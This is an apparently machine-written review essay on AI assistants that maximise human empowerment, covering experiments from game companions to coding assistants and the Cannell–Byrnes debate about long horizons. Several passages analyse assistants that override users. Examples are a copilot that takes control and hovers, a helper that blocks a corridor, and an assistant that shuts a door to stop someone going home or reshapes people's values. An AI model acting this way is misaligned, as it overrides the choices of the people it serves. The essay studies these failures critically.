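An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment splits the roles that a single agent plays in the original definition. The person's actions go into the channel, and the assistant's actions affect which channel she gets. If Aᴴ stands for the person's actions, her n-step empowerment is

Eₙᴴ(s) = max I(A₁ᴴ, …, Aₙᴴ; Sₙ | S₀ = s)

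The assistant tries to put the person it is helping in states where her empowerment is high. It needs to know what she can do, what she can perceive and how the world responds, but not what she wants.

The usual alternative is goal inference. The assistant starts with a list of goals the person might have, watches what she does, and raises the probability of the goals that fit. This goes wrong if her real goal isn't on the list, or if she acts in ways the assistant's model of her doesn't expect. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot using goal inference wrongly concludes that she wants B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

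Du and colleagues also argue that empowerment leaves the person in charge. If heavy objects block a hallway, their robot clears a path so that the person can walk through, rather than carrying her.

### Game companions and robots

An early version of the idea came from computer games. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a companion character that would behave sensibly in games whose designers can't script every situation. Their companion gives each of its possible actions the score

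0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

and takes the action with the highest score. Transfer empowerment is the capacity from the companion's actions to what the player later observes, and it rewards the companion for staying where it can affect the player. All three terms are 2-step capacities, averaged over the moves that the other characters might make first. There is no planning discount.

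Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the companion in staged scenes in a small dungeon game. They describe what it did in each scene, but they had no baselines, success rates or human players. In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion kills the enemy whenever the player's empowerment has any weight. In another, the player walks down a narrow corridor. The companion's own empowerment is low there, so it would stay in the room if that were its only motive, but transfer empowerment makes it follow the player.

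The 2-step horizon caused a problem because the companion protected the player only if the horizon was longer than the number of health points the player had left. Otherwise the player couldn't die within the horizon, so an injury didn't reduce empowerment. A short horizon makes ten pits look as good as ten rooms for the same reason. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by changing the companion's model of the game so that an injured character's actions sometimes fail, and fail more often with worse injuries. Empowerment then falls with every injury, even at a short horizon. They say that a long enough horizon would make this fix unnecessary but would take more computation. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, a 2018 paper on faster methods for games, also identifies long horizons as the main obstacle to using empowerment there.

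The companion also tended to avoid the player, because it treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers fixed this by leaving out player actions that would probably kill it. They chose the weights and made these repairs on the same scenes they used as the test, so the results show that the method can produce companion-like behaviour, but not how well it would do in a new game. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) says that for the method to work, progress in the game should bring the player more options. That paper also reverses the sign of the player's term to create enemies.

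Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, apply similar quantities to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. A robot can't easily work out what "harm" means, so Salge and Polani propose a capacity for each law:

| Asimov's law | Proposed substitute | Channel |
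|---|---|---|
| Don't harm people or let them come to harm | Human empowerment | From the human's actions to the human's sensors |
| Obey orders | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the human's actions to the robot's sensors |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors |

The transfer term measures the person's influence over the robot, which is the opposite direction from the one in the game. When two agents share control of something, more control for one can mean less for the other, so a robot that maximises its influence over what a person observes has a reason to take control from her. Maximising her influence over the robot instead gives it a reason to respond to her predictably, and she can then learn to direct it by gesture.

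The evidence is a set of simulated maps showing how a person's empowerment varies with the robot's position. In one, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks the person's way. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass, and low when it stands right beside her and gets in her way. When the robot is too far away to affect her within the horizon, its exact position makes no difference to her empowerment. Blocking the beam raises her empowerment only when she is close enough to walk through, so a robot following this map wouldn't block the beam in advance for someone still crossing the room.

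Salge and Polani call the time horizon the "central free parameter" and a critical limitation. They say a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit, but it would resist anything that restricts people now to give them more freedom later, such as environmental laws. They also conjecture, without testing it, that a long enough horizon would make two of their three quantities unnecessary, because a robot that looks far ahead would protect itself and stay responsive to keep the human's empowerment high.

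Another difficulty is that they use the open-loop form of empowerment, so the person can't respond to what the robot does within the horizon. Much of a helper's value comes from the person and the helper responding to each other.

### Helping with an unknown goal

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference directly, and then tried a simplified version with people. Their assistant learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward at each step is

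R = R₀ + c × Eᴴ(s)

R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, Eᴴ(s) is an estimate of the person's empowerment over a fixed horizon, and c is the weight on that estimate. The system therefore has both a horizon and a planning discount.

The comparison used a grid in which blocks trap a simulated person trying to reach a goal. Only the assistant can move the blocks. The assistant estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random paths and taking the logarithm of the number of different final states. Each starting position had 100 trials of up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, for successful trials, the average number of steps to the goal.

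| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
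| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Maximises the cheap substitute described below | 99%, 8.8 steps | 100%, 6.7 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never moved the block away. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved it to give her more room. But when the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference was as reliable as maximising empowerment, and faster. Maximising empowerment here protects against being wrong about the goal, but makes the route longer.

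For real-time use, Du and colleagues replaced the capacity with a quantity that takes much less computation. The assistant simulates a few random action sequences and measures the variance of the final states. The variance is high in states from which the person could end up in very different places, but it can rank states differently than empowerment does. If someone can reach only the points −5 and +5 on a line, the variance is 25 and her empowerment is 1 bit. If she can reach every whole number from −5 to +5, the variance is only 10, but her empowerment is 3.46 bits. (Both variances assume that all her end points are equally likely.) Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance, although they reduce her control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes weak noise that is the same everywhere.

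They tested it on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant was a copilot that could override the player's controls. It couldn't see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 actions and received a reward for landing in the right place. The baseline was the same copilot without the empowerment bonus. With simulated pilots, the landing rates were:

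| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Baseline copilot | Copilot with empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 with the bonus and 5.55 without it. They felt somewhat more in control with the bonus, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

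The bonus helped by making the copilot slow and steady the lander. It needed a small weight, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, a failure later cited in a forum debate about long horizons. The study shows that a small bonus for stability improves a copilot that already has a reward for landing. It doesn't test empowerment as the whole objective, and because the player and the copilot steer the same lander, the bonus doesn't separate the player's influence from the copilot's.

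### Using the other agent's actual behaviour

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator for trying out the other agent's actions. They therefore dropped the maximum from the definition and used the other agent's actual behaviour. They call that agent the leader, and they measure its choice in one of three ways:

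- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The helper maximises a discounted sum of the leader's choice. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its final state. In a noisy world it is larger, because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty the leader can't control. A leader blown about by the wind could therefore have high entropic choice without any control over where it ends up.

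Immediate choice is an even odder objective, because a helper that maximises it has a reason to keep the leader undecided. A leader that picks equally among four moves scores 2 bits. If it knows where it is going and takes one move 97% of the time and the others 1% each, it scores only 0.24 bits.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' first experiments are the most direct test of the horizon in this line of work. The leader, a simulated agent, has learned to go to an apple in a small grid. In one scenario, a door blocks its way, and only the helper can hold it open by standing on a switch. In the other, the apple lies at the closed end of a corridor that the helper could block. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps with planning discounts of 0.1 and 0.7.

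The helper opened the door and kept out of the corridor with long horizons and the higher discount factor, but failed to open the door with short horizons and the lower factor. A discount factor of 0.1 reduces a benefit three steps away to a thousandth of its value, so the helper has little reason to walk to the switch.

In the corridor scenario, combining a short horizon with a high discount factor was harmful because the helper went to the entrance and blocked it. A leader in a dead end has few options over the next step or two, so the helper planned ahead to keep the leader out, even though the apple was inside. Planning further ahead can therefore make things worse if the score counts only near-term options.

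They also ran the method of Du and colleagues at the same three horizons, and no horizon worked in both scenarios:

| Horizon | Did the helper open the door? | Did it keep out of the leader's way? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | No | Yes |
| 3 steps | Yes | No |
| 12 steps | No | No |

Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the method failed at 12 steps because its estimate of empowerment mixes the helper's range of outcomes with the leader's. Their own measure avoids this by treating the helper's actions as given. If they are right, the failure isn't evidence against long horizons themselves.

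For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, because longer horizons took too much computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a partner that moved at random, so the measure tracked success. A helper trained to increase the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's real reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained this way shielded the leader from its pursuers and did better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. They think this was because the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches it, while its choice gives the helpers feedback at every step.

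### Learning how much one action matters

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also use the person's actual behaviour, but they keep the mutual information and replace the fixed horizon with a random one. Their quantity, effective empowerment, is

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s)

where aᴴ is the person's next action and s⁺ is the state at a geometric stopping time set by γ, much like the one that Ji and colleagues use. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over the states the person visits, with the same γ.

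Unlike capacity, this measures the influence of a single action rather than a whole plan, and it uses the person's actual habits rather than the most informative way to act. States she would never visit therefore don't count, which partly answers the complaint that empowerment gives worthless states full weight. The disadvantage is that a new option adds nothing until she starts to use it.

The mutual information is an average of

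log [ P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

The logarithm above is 2 bits if knowing her action makes the state that follows four times as likely. Estimating the two probabilities separately would be hard when a state is an image, so Myers and colleagues estimate their ratio by contrastive learning. They train neural networks to pick out the true future state from a batch of others, once with her current action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm and serves as the assistant's reward. The method doesn't need a simulator or a list of goals, but the assistant must be able to see the person's actions.

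When the grid from Du and colleagues had two blocks, the new method did about as well as the older one but learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, the new method did much better, while the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The other test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The human cook was a model trained to imitate human players. The average rewards were:

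| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained with effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, beating random moves by 21% to 40%. But the baselines were weak, since neither of the other trained assistants clearly beat random moves in any kitchen.

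In one Coordination Ring episode, one pot was nearly full of onions and another was empty. The human put an onion in the empty pot, and the assistant then added another to the same pot. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced a soup sooner, but the assistant was rewarded for making the human's actions matter.

Myers and colleagues didn't test the method on real people. They also assumed there was only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) has since shown that an assistant that aims to empower one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment.

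### Coding assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then write too much, guessing at decisions the programmer hasn't made. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to stop after writing the obvious part.

They use effective empowerment with γ = 0, which looks at a single action. The information that a programmer's next piece of text carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of that text:

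I(next text; future text) ≤ H(next text)

Text that anyone could predict gives the programmer little empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it. To build training examples, the researchers cut a program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution written by a model that stood in for a human. The model that estimated the probabilities was given only the code so far, not the problem.

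The bound implies that predictable text has little empowerment, but unpredictable text may still not matter. If what the programmer types stays in the file, the later text reveals it completely, and the bound holds with equality. An arbitrary variable name then has as much empowerment as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm. The same problem arises for an agent that senses every action it takes.

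Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with simulated programmers on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The baselines included untrained assistants, with and without a limit on suggestion length, and assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the best baseline for comparison.

| Assistant model | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer | Gemma-3-27B as programmer |
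|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2%, against 17.0% | 17.6%, against 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8%, against 19.8% | 17.8%, against 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.9%, against 17.4% | 17.0%, against 10.1% |

The standard errors are about one to two percentage points, which makes five of the six differences convincing. Short suggestions are easy to accept even when they don't help much. The Llama programmer accepted a larger share of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (words or parts of words), but solved fewer problems with that assistant.

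Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a coding problem without knowing which was which. One had the new training. The other did not, and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 13. While 61% found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, that majority could easily be due to chance.

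The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long, so people may simply have liked the shorter interruptions. The simulated tests address this better, since they included trained assistants that made short suggestions. The assistant in the simulated tests wrote only continuations with a probability above about 80%, while the threshold in the human study was about 6%, which the researchers chose after a pilot study.

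### Which timescale does each system use?

The systems have moved away from n-step capacity over time.

| System | What it measures | Timescale of the score | Planning discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guckelsberger and colleagues | Capacity to later observations | 2 steps | None |
| Salge and Polani | Capacity to later observations | Fixed and short | None |
| Du and colleagues, grid | Logarithm of the number of final states | Fixed | Yes |
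| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Variance of final positions | Fixed | Yes |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Variety of states or actions under actual behaviour | 1, 3 or 12 steps, then 1 step in larger games | Yes |
| Myers and colleagues | Influence of one action under actual behaviour | Random, set by γ | Yes, with the same γ |
| Ellis and colleagues | Predictability of the next text | One action | None |

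The objection that the horizon is arbitrary applies fully to the first five rows. In two of those systems, a short horizon did practical harm by leading the game companion to ignore injuries and the altruistic helper to block the corridor. The missing limit and the flat landscape arise at long horizons, so they hardly matter for systems that look only a few steps ahead. Ignoring the path is less serious where there is a planning discount, because an assistant that adds up scores along the way would prefer scholarship Q to scholarship P.

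Effective empowerment uses a random end point instead of a fixed horizon, so it doesn't depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. But it still doesn't account for the path, even with the discounted sum. Suppose the graduate picks each option open to her with equal probability. With P, her choice of city also determines her job, so it carries 1 bit and she has no further choice. With Q, her choice of city affects the final state only if the random end point falls during the year abroad, so it carries 1 − γ bits. Her choice of job carries 1 bit one step later, which is discounted to γ bits. The total for Q is (1 − γ) + γ = 1 bit, the same as for P.

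Because it measures one action at a time, effective empowerment also undervalues control that a person can exercise repeatedly. Suppose someone sets a lamp to on or off at random every evening, and the switch always works. At γ = 0.9, the lamp's state at the random end point matches tonight's setting only 55% of the time, so tonight's choice is worth 0.007 bits and the discounted total over all future evenings is 0.07 bits. If the switch jammed permanently after its first use, that one choice would be worth 1 bit, so an assistant maximising this total would provide the switch that jams instead of the one that keeps working.

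The coding assistant uses the shortest timescale, since only the next piece of text affects which continuations it learns to write. That may suit autocompletion, where the programmer takes over again within seconds, but it would work poorly for an assistant whose actions have effects for months.

Neither of the two studies with human participants used n-step capacity. The Lunar Lander copilot used a variance bonus on top of a reward for landing, and the coding assistant used a threshold on predictability. The formal faults of n-step capacity are therefore no reason to dismiss these results, but the results are also poor evidence that maximising n-step capacity would help people.

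## Does a long enough horizon make empowerment a stand-in for what people want?

Most of these assistants looked only a few steps ahead. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an online essay that drew a long debate, Jacob Cannell argues for looking very far ahead. He thinks that over a long enough future, maximising people's empowerment amounts to serving their values, whatever those are.

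Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same means. A researcher who wants to cure a disease and an architect who wants to build a cathedral would both do better with more money, health, knowledge and allies. He concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". He also thinks such a model would be fragile because values change over time, so its errors would compound as the AI planned further ahead.

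In the comments he puts the claim as a formula. With γ for the discount factor, it is

lim (γ → 1) f( Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ γᵗ V(wₜ) )

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the person values that state, P is how much power she has in it, and f is a planner that turns an objective into a plan. Under the formula, as the person becomes more patient, the best plan for gaining power approaches the best plan for getting what she values. Cannell refers to convergence theorems without naming one, but the closest are probably Turner and colleagues' results on power-seeking.

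The "almost" in the title refers to short-term wants. An AI that maximised only long-run empowerment would never approve of an expensive meal eaten alone at home, so Cannell would add a learned model of what people want in the near future, which he expects to be the easier part to learn. He thinks such cases are rarer than they look. An evening out with friends, for example, uses up money but builds social ties, which are also a form of power. He concedes that the convergence fails for some goals, such as a wish to die.

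### Shared means and different ends

Suppose someone puts £100 into an account that grows by 5% a year. Once a year she decides whether to spend the money, and the thirtieth decision is her last chance to withdraw it. If she is patient, she should wait until then, when she will have about £432, whether she wants to buy a boat or a piano.

A machine that maximised her long-horizon empowerment would also wait, but it would still be waiting at the thirtieth decision, because spending the money is a step she can't undo, and such steps never raise long-horizon empowerment. It agrees with every patient saver on 29 decisions out of 30, and a later deadline could bring that share as close to 100% as you like. But the machine's plan is worth nothing to any of these savers, because each gets all her value from the last decision, when she spends the money.

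Steven Byrnes makes this objection in general terms in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He uses T for the things people ultimately want, such as truth, beauty, friendship and fun, and P for the power they would gather to get them. An AI that wants people to end up with as much power as possible helps them pursue P but opposes them when they exchange it for T, even though they gathered P in order to get T.

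Cannell replies that the argument needs a time gap between gaining power and using it. If the AI's objective were people's empowerment in 2048, that objective would not depend on how they used their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this objective would avoid the problem. But an AI that always aims to make people powerful later would never favor their using that power now, because the target date would keep moving into the future.

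The fixed date works, but it is a horizon somebody has to choose. Until 2048 the AI still has a reason to discourage spending, and people who die before then get little from the arrangement. Cannell suggests generalising the date to a continuous schedule, with a learned discount rate and a learned model of short-term values. This seems sensible, but it brings back much of the value learning that empowerment was supposed to replace.

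Another worry is that the AI would change what people want. In the comments on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner compares a person's changing values to water running downhill, with too many rivers leading to the ocean. People who start with different values could end up with the same ones and forget what they first wanted. For example, an AI whose only objective was to empower people might turn both a kind person and a sadist into someone who wants power for its own sake. Cannell answers that such an AI has no incentive to alter anyone's long-term values.

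Whether he is right depends on how the AI uses the score. A state's empowerment is a maximum over everything the person could do there, so her wishes don't affect it. But they do affect the total if the AI adds up the scores of all the states she will visit, because they determine where she goes. A person who has lost the desire to spend her savings gives a higher total than one who still has it. The 2048 objective would therefore give the AI an incentive to remove that desire, but only until 2048.

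Cannell also answers that an AI more capable than people could produce wealth more easily by itself than by making them greedier, and that it would have to preserve a person's identity for the power to count as hers. The first point may well be true, but it gives the AI no reason to leave her values alone when changing them is easy. Steiner replies to the second that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change whatever the definition left open. A definition that leaves little open is hard to write because people's goals are partly undetermined. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes how difficult it is to distinguish good ways of changing someone's goals, such as giving advice, from manipulation.

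### Would a longer horizon land the spacecraft?

One commenter on the essay objected that people sometimes want to give up options to commit themselves to something, as when tourists board a submarine or protesters have themselves tied to trees. The commenter cited the Lunar Lander copilot of Du and colleagues, which hovered and overrode the player when the weight on empowerment was too large. A player who wants to land is also choosing to give up options, since a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

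Cannell thinks the game is too short to be evidence against his view. He says hovering maximises only short-sighted empowerment. If the craft had limited fuel, running out meant a fatal crash, and the crew could go on with a mission for years after landing, the best plan for empowerment would be to land safely.

He is right that a longer horizon would remove the reason to hover forever. If the craft has fuel for 20 steps and the horizon is 10, the crash lies beyond the horizon, so it doesn't lower the score. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, nearly all the states worth having are on the ground.

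But the player also wanted to land between two flags that the copilot couldn't see, and a long horizon gives the copilot no reason to favour that spot over any other with equally many options. If the craft can't take off again, landing anywhere rules out every other site, so an empowerment maximiser also has a reason to delay landing until the fuel is nearly gone. A player who had already chosen a site would still find this copilot frustrating, though somewhat less so than the original.

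The commenter replied that a short cut-off makes the AI short-sighted, a long one makes it stop people from ever spending their money, and a fixed one creates odd behaviour around the cut-off. Nobody has run the version with limited fuel, so Cannell's answer is still a thought experiment. I expect the craft would land in that version, but this would show only that empowerment can favour survival, a goal that nearly everyone shares.

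### Are fun and friendship only means?

In his comment on the essay, Byrnes separates three claims: that an AGI (an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would have a robust concept of empowerment, that training could make it want to maximise humanity's empowerment, and that this would be good. He doubts all three. He has no idea how he would spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle, so he doesn't think his own concept of empowerment is robust. Cannell says he isn't claiming anything about what an AGI would learn, since he would build the objective in, which leaves the question of whether the objective is good.

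Byrnes thinks even a long horizon doesn't make empowerment a stand-in for what people want, because people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. They start to play and explore long before they could know that this will make them more powerful. Cannell thinks fun, curiosity and social status are parts or approximations of an underlying drive for empowerment. In his view, the values that depart from it are almost all connected with sex and are also the most likely to change.

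The disagreement is partly about evolution, but knowing why a desire evolved doesn't settle what people want. A taste for sweet things probably helped our ancestors find energy, but people also enjoy sweeteners that contain none. Similarly, play may have spread because it made children more capable, but children want the play itself. A machine that gave a child the capability without the fun would deprive her of what she wanted, even though it provided what evolution selected for.

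Byrnes gives the example of trust between friends. If a system of automatically enforced contracts coordinated people better than trust does, an AI that maximised their power might install it and remove their feelings of friendship, which would no longer serve a purpose. Byrnes would count that as a loss. Cannell expects a model of short-term values and a conservative definition of humanity to prevent it, but then those two additions, rather than the empowerment term, would be protecting friendship.

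### What has to go into the formula

Cannell introduces empowerment as channel capacity, following Klyubin and colleagues. If P in his formula is n-step capacity with a very long horizon, the formula fails. In a deterministic world where the agent can wait and can undo every move, all states have the same score. The planner on the formula's left-hand side therefore has no reason to prefer one state to another, but a patient person in the same world still wants to go to her favourite place.

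When some moves are irreversible, patience can make the reward-maximising plan agree less often with the empowerment-maximising one. The traveller with one coin can reach 23 states, and keeping the coin maximises her long-horizon empowerment. Suppose she can wait in any state and each state has an independent reward from the same continuous distribution. If her discount factor γ is close to 0, only her next state matters. That state can be the platform with the coin or with either of the two tickets, so keeping the coin is best for one reward function in three. If γ is close to 1, only the state where she settles matters, so keeping the coin is best only when the platform with the coin has the highest reward of all 23 states, which is true of one reward function in 23.

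Convergence does hold for some earlier choices. Suppose she has to leave the platform for either the northern town, which has 15 places, or the southern town, which has 5. Her favourite place is in the north for three-quarters of reward functions, and the north also has more empowerment, at 3.91 bits against 2.32. Turner and colleagues' theorems describe this kind of agreement. It holds for most but not all goals, and it doesn't help her choose where to go once she is in the north.

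POWER would suit the formula better because it is built from values, but it also stops varying across reversible moves unless γ is clearly below 1. Cannell considers matching the AI's discount rate to people's, but warns that going too far in that direction undoes the convergence.

He also notes that capacity, like POWER, counts actions that nobody could find, such as the keystrokes that would give anyone billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He wants a measure limited to what an agent could feasibly compute. The lack of one so far doesn't worry him, because an AI seeking power for itself would need one too.

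I don't find this reassuring. A selfish AI that wants paperclips, for example, can work out what it needs to make them without a general measure of power. A flaw in the measure could therefore ruin the helpful design while leaving the dangerous one intact.

In one commenter's example of how large the flaw could be, a machine puts a person in front of a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. She would have enormous channel capacity but no way to get what she wants. Computing capacity from what she knows would solve the problem for actions whose effects she hasn't learned, but not for a box whose rule she knows and can't work through in her head.

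### When does empowerment prepare someone for an unknown goal?

Cannell's better argument for leaving out people's values doesn't require everyone to want the same plan. He says we know so little about what people will want in the distant future that we should spread our uncertainty as evenly as possible over the goals they might have. Maximising empowerment is then equivalent to maximising the expected result over that spread, at least for a wide class of values.

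The guarantee that Ji and colleagues prove for finite worlds, of a return of at least about half the agent's empowerment, is close to this. In full, if every state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, then

J ≥ I / (c √(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

Here J is the average return of the best skill once the agent knows the rewards, and I is the agent's empowerment in nats. Ji and colleagues describe the result as a partial answer to the hypothesis that empowerment helps with a wide range of tasks.

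The proof starts from the fact that the best skill must do at least as well as any given skill and at least as well as the average of all of them. The agent therefore gains whenever its skills lead to different distributions of states. Empowerment can be large only if those distributions differ, so large empowerment guarantees a gain.

In these results, the variance of each reward is proportional to the number of states, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how finely the world is divided into states. For example, splitting every room into two half-rooms leaves the distribution of returns unchanged if each skill spends equal time in both halves.

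The guarantee is loose when there are many outcomes. An agent that can choose perfectly between two outcomes has a guaranteed return of 0.34 and an actual average return of 0.80. With 100 outcomes, the guarantee is 2.3 and the actual average is about 25. The guarantee also applies to each state separately. As γ approaches 1 in a reversible world, all states have the same empowerment and therefore the same guarantee, so an assistant can't use it to decide which state to move someone toward.

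**Empowerment doesn't rank states by their returns.** Ji and colleagues compare two reliable outcomes with three less reliable ones. Each attempt at one of the three succeeds 23 times in 30, or about 77% of the time, and a failed attempt leads to one of the other two. The three outcomes give less empowerment but better returns. Part of the difference in returns comes from the paper's scaling, which makes rewards vary more with three outcomes than with two. If rewards vary equally in both cases, the two reliable outcomes give better returns, but raising the success rate to 80% puts the three outcomes ahead again.

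| | Two certain outcomes | Three outcomes, 77% success | Three outcomes, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Average return, rewards scaled by number of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Average return, rewards equally variable | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A third chance of something good can be worth more than perfect control over two outcomes, and mutual information penalises unreliability more heavily than the average return does.

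**Empowerment fails as a stand-in when people care about some differences between outcomes and not others.** Suppose a lift has 1,024 buttons, each leading to a different floor. The passenger has almost 10 bits of empowerment if γ is close to 1. But if all the floors are equally good or equally bad for her, she gains nothing from being able to choose. Ji and colleagues construct a case like this for any number of skills, in which the benefit is exactly zero.

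The guarantee also shrinks in less extreme cases, because it is multiplied by the standard deviation of rewards along the direction in which they vary least. If people are always indifferent to even one difference between states, that factor is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, though the agent may still gain something.

People are indifferent to many differences between states, but they have strong and fairly predictable preferences about others, such as whether they are in pain. An assistant that knew only this would have reason to prefer a single reliable choice between illness and health to the lift with 1,024 buttons. Effective empowerment already leaves out states that a person would never visit, and Myers and colleagues say they aim to help her reach the states she wants, not all states. Assuming that people want some states more than others departs from the even spread of goals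 that the guarantee requires, but it seems the better assumption for an actual person.

**It doesn't carry over to smooth rewards in continuous worlds.** Suppose someone can place her chair on any of 1,024 marks inside a circle with a radius of one centimetre. She again has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but if her comfort changes by at most one unit per metre, her choice of mark can change it by at most 0.02 units. If she could instead choose between two spots ten metres apart, she would have only about 1 bit, but her choice could change her comfort by as much as 10 units.

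Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinct skills can end inside a ball this small. They also prove that with a continuous range of end points, empowerment is infinite while the limit on the benefit stays the same. Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues do, would make the marks on the floor indistinguishable and bring the first score down to nearly zero. But a centimetre that doesn't matter when placing a chair is very important in surgery, so whoever sets the noise has to know which differences matter to the person.

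## How does an assistant that maximises human empowerment go wrong, and do goal-based measures do better?

Some of an empowering assistant's mistakes come from how its objective treats time, and changing the horizon or discounting could prevent them, but other mistakes remain at any horizon.

### The one-way door

Suppose a person can move freely among seven rooms. A one-way door leads from the rooms to her home, where she wants to be. Her home is a single state that she never leaves. An assistant can leave the door open or shut it for good.

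While the door is open, she can reach eight places, so her long-horizon empowerment is 3 bits. Once she is home, it is 0. If the assistant shuts the door, she can always reach the other seven places, so her empowerment stays at log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

An assistant that compared only her current scores would leave the door open, since 3 is more than 2.81. But suppose it adds up her empowerment over time, with a planning discount γ, and expects her to go home after k steps. The two totals are then

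open: 3 (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

shut: 2.81 / (1 − γ)

The assistant shuts the door if γᵏ is above 0.064, where k is the number of steps until the person would leave. It therefore shuts the door on anyone who would leave within 26 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 273 steps at γ = 0.99. If it doesn't know when the person will leave but assumes the same chance at every step, a 0.07% chance per step is enough for it to shut the door at γ = 0.99. Someone keener to go home would leave sooner, so the assistant gains more by stopping her.

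The assistant's decision also depends on how big her home is. If she could move among eight rooms at home, she would have 3 bits of empowerment there, and the assistant would keep the door open whether or not she wanted to leave.

A shorter horizon doesn't help, because a single state scores zero at every horizon and the rooms score more. Lowering the planning discount factor helps. At γ = 0.5, the assistant shuts the door only if she would leave within three steps, but it also ignores most dangers further ahead.

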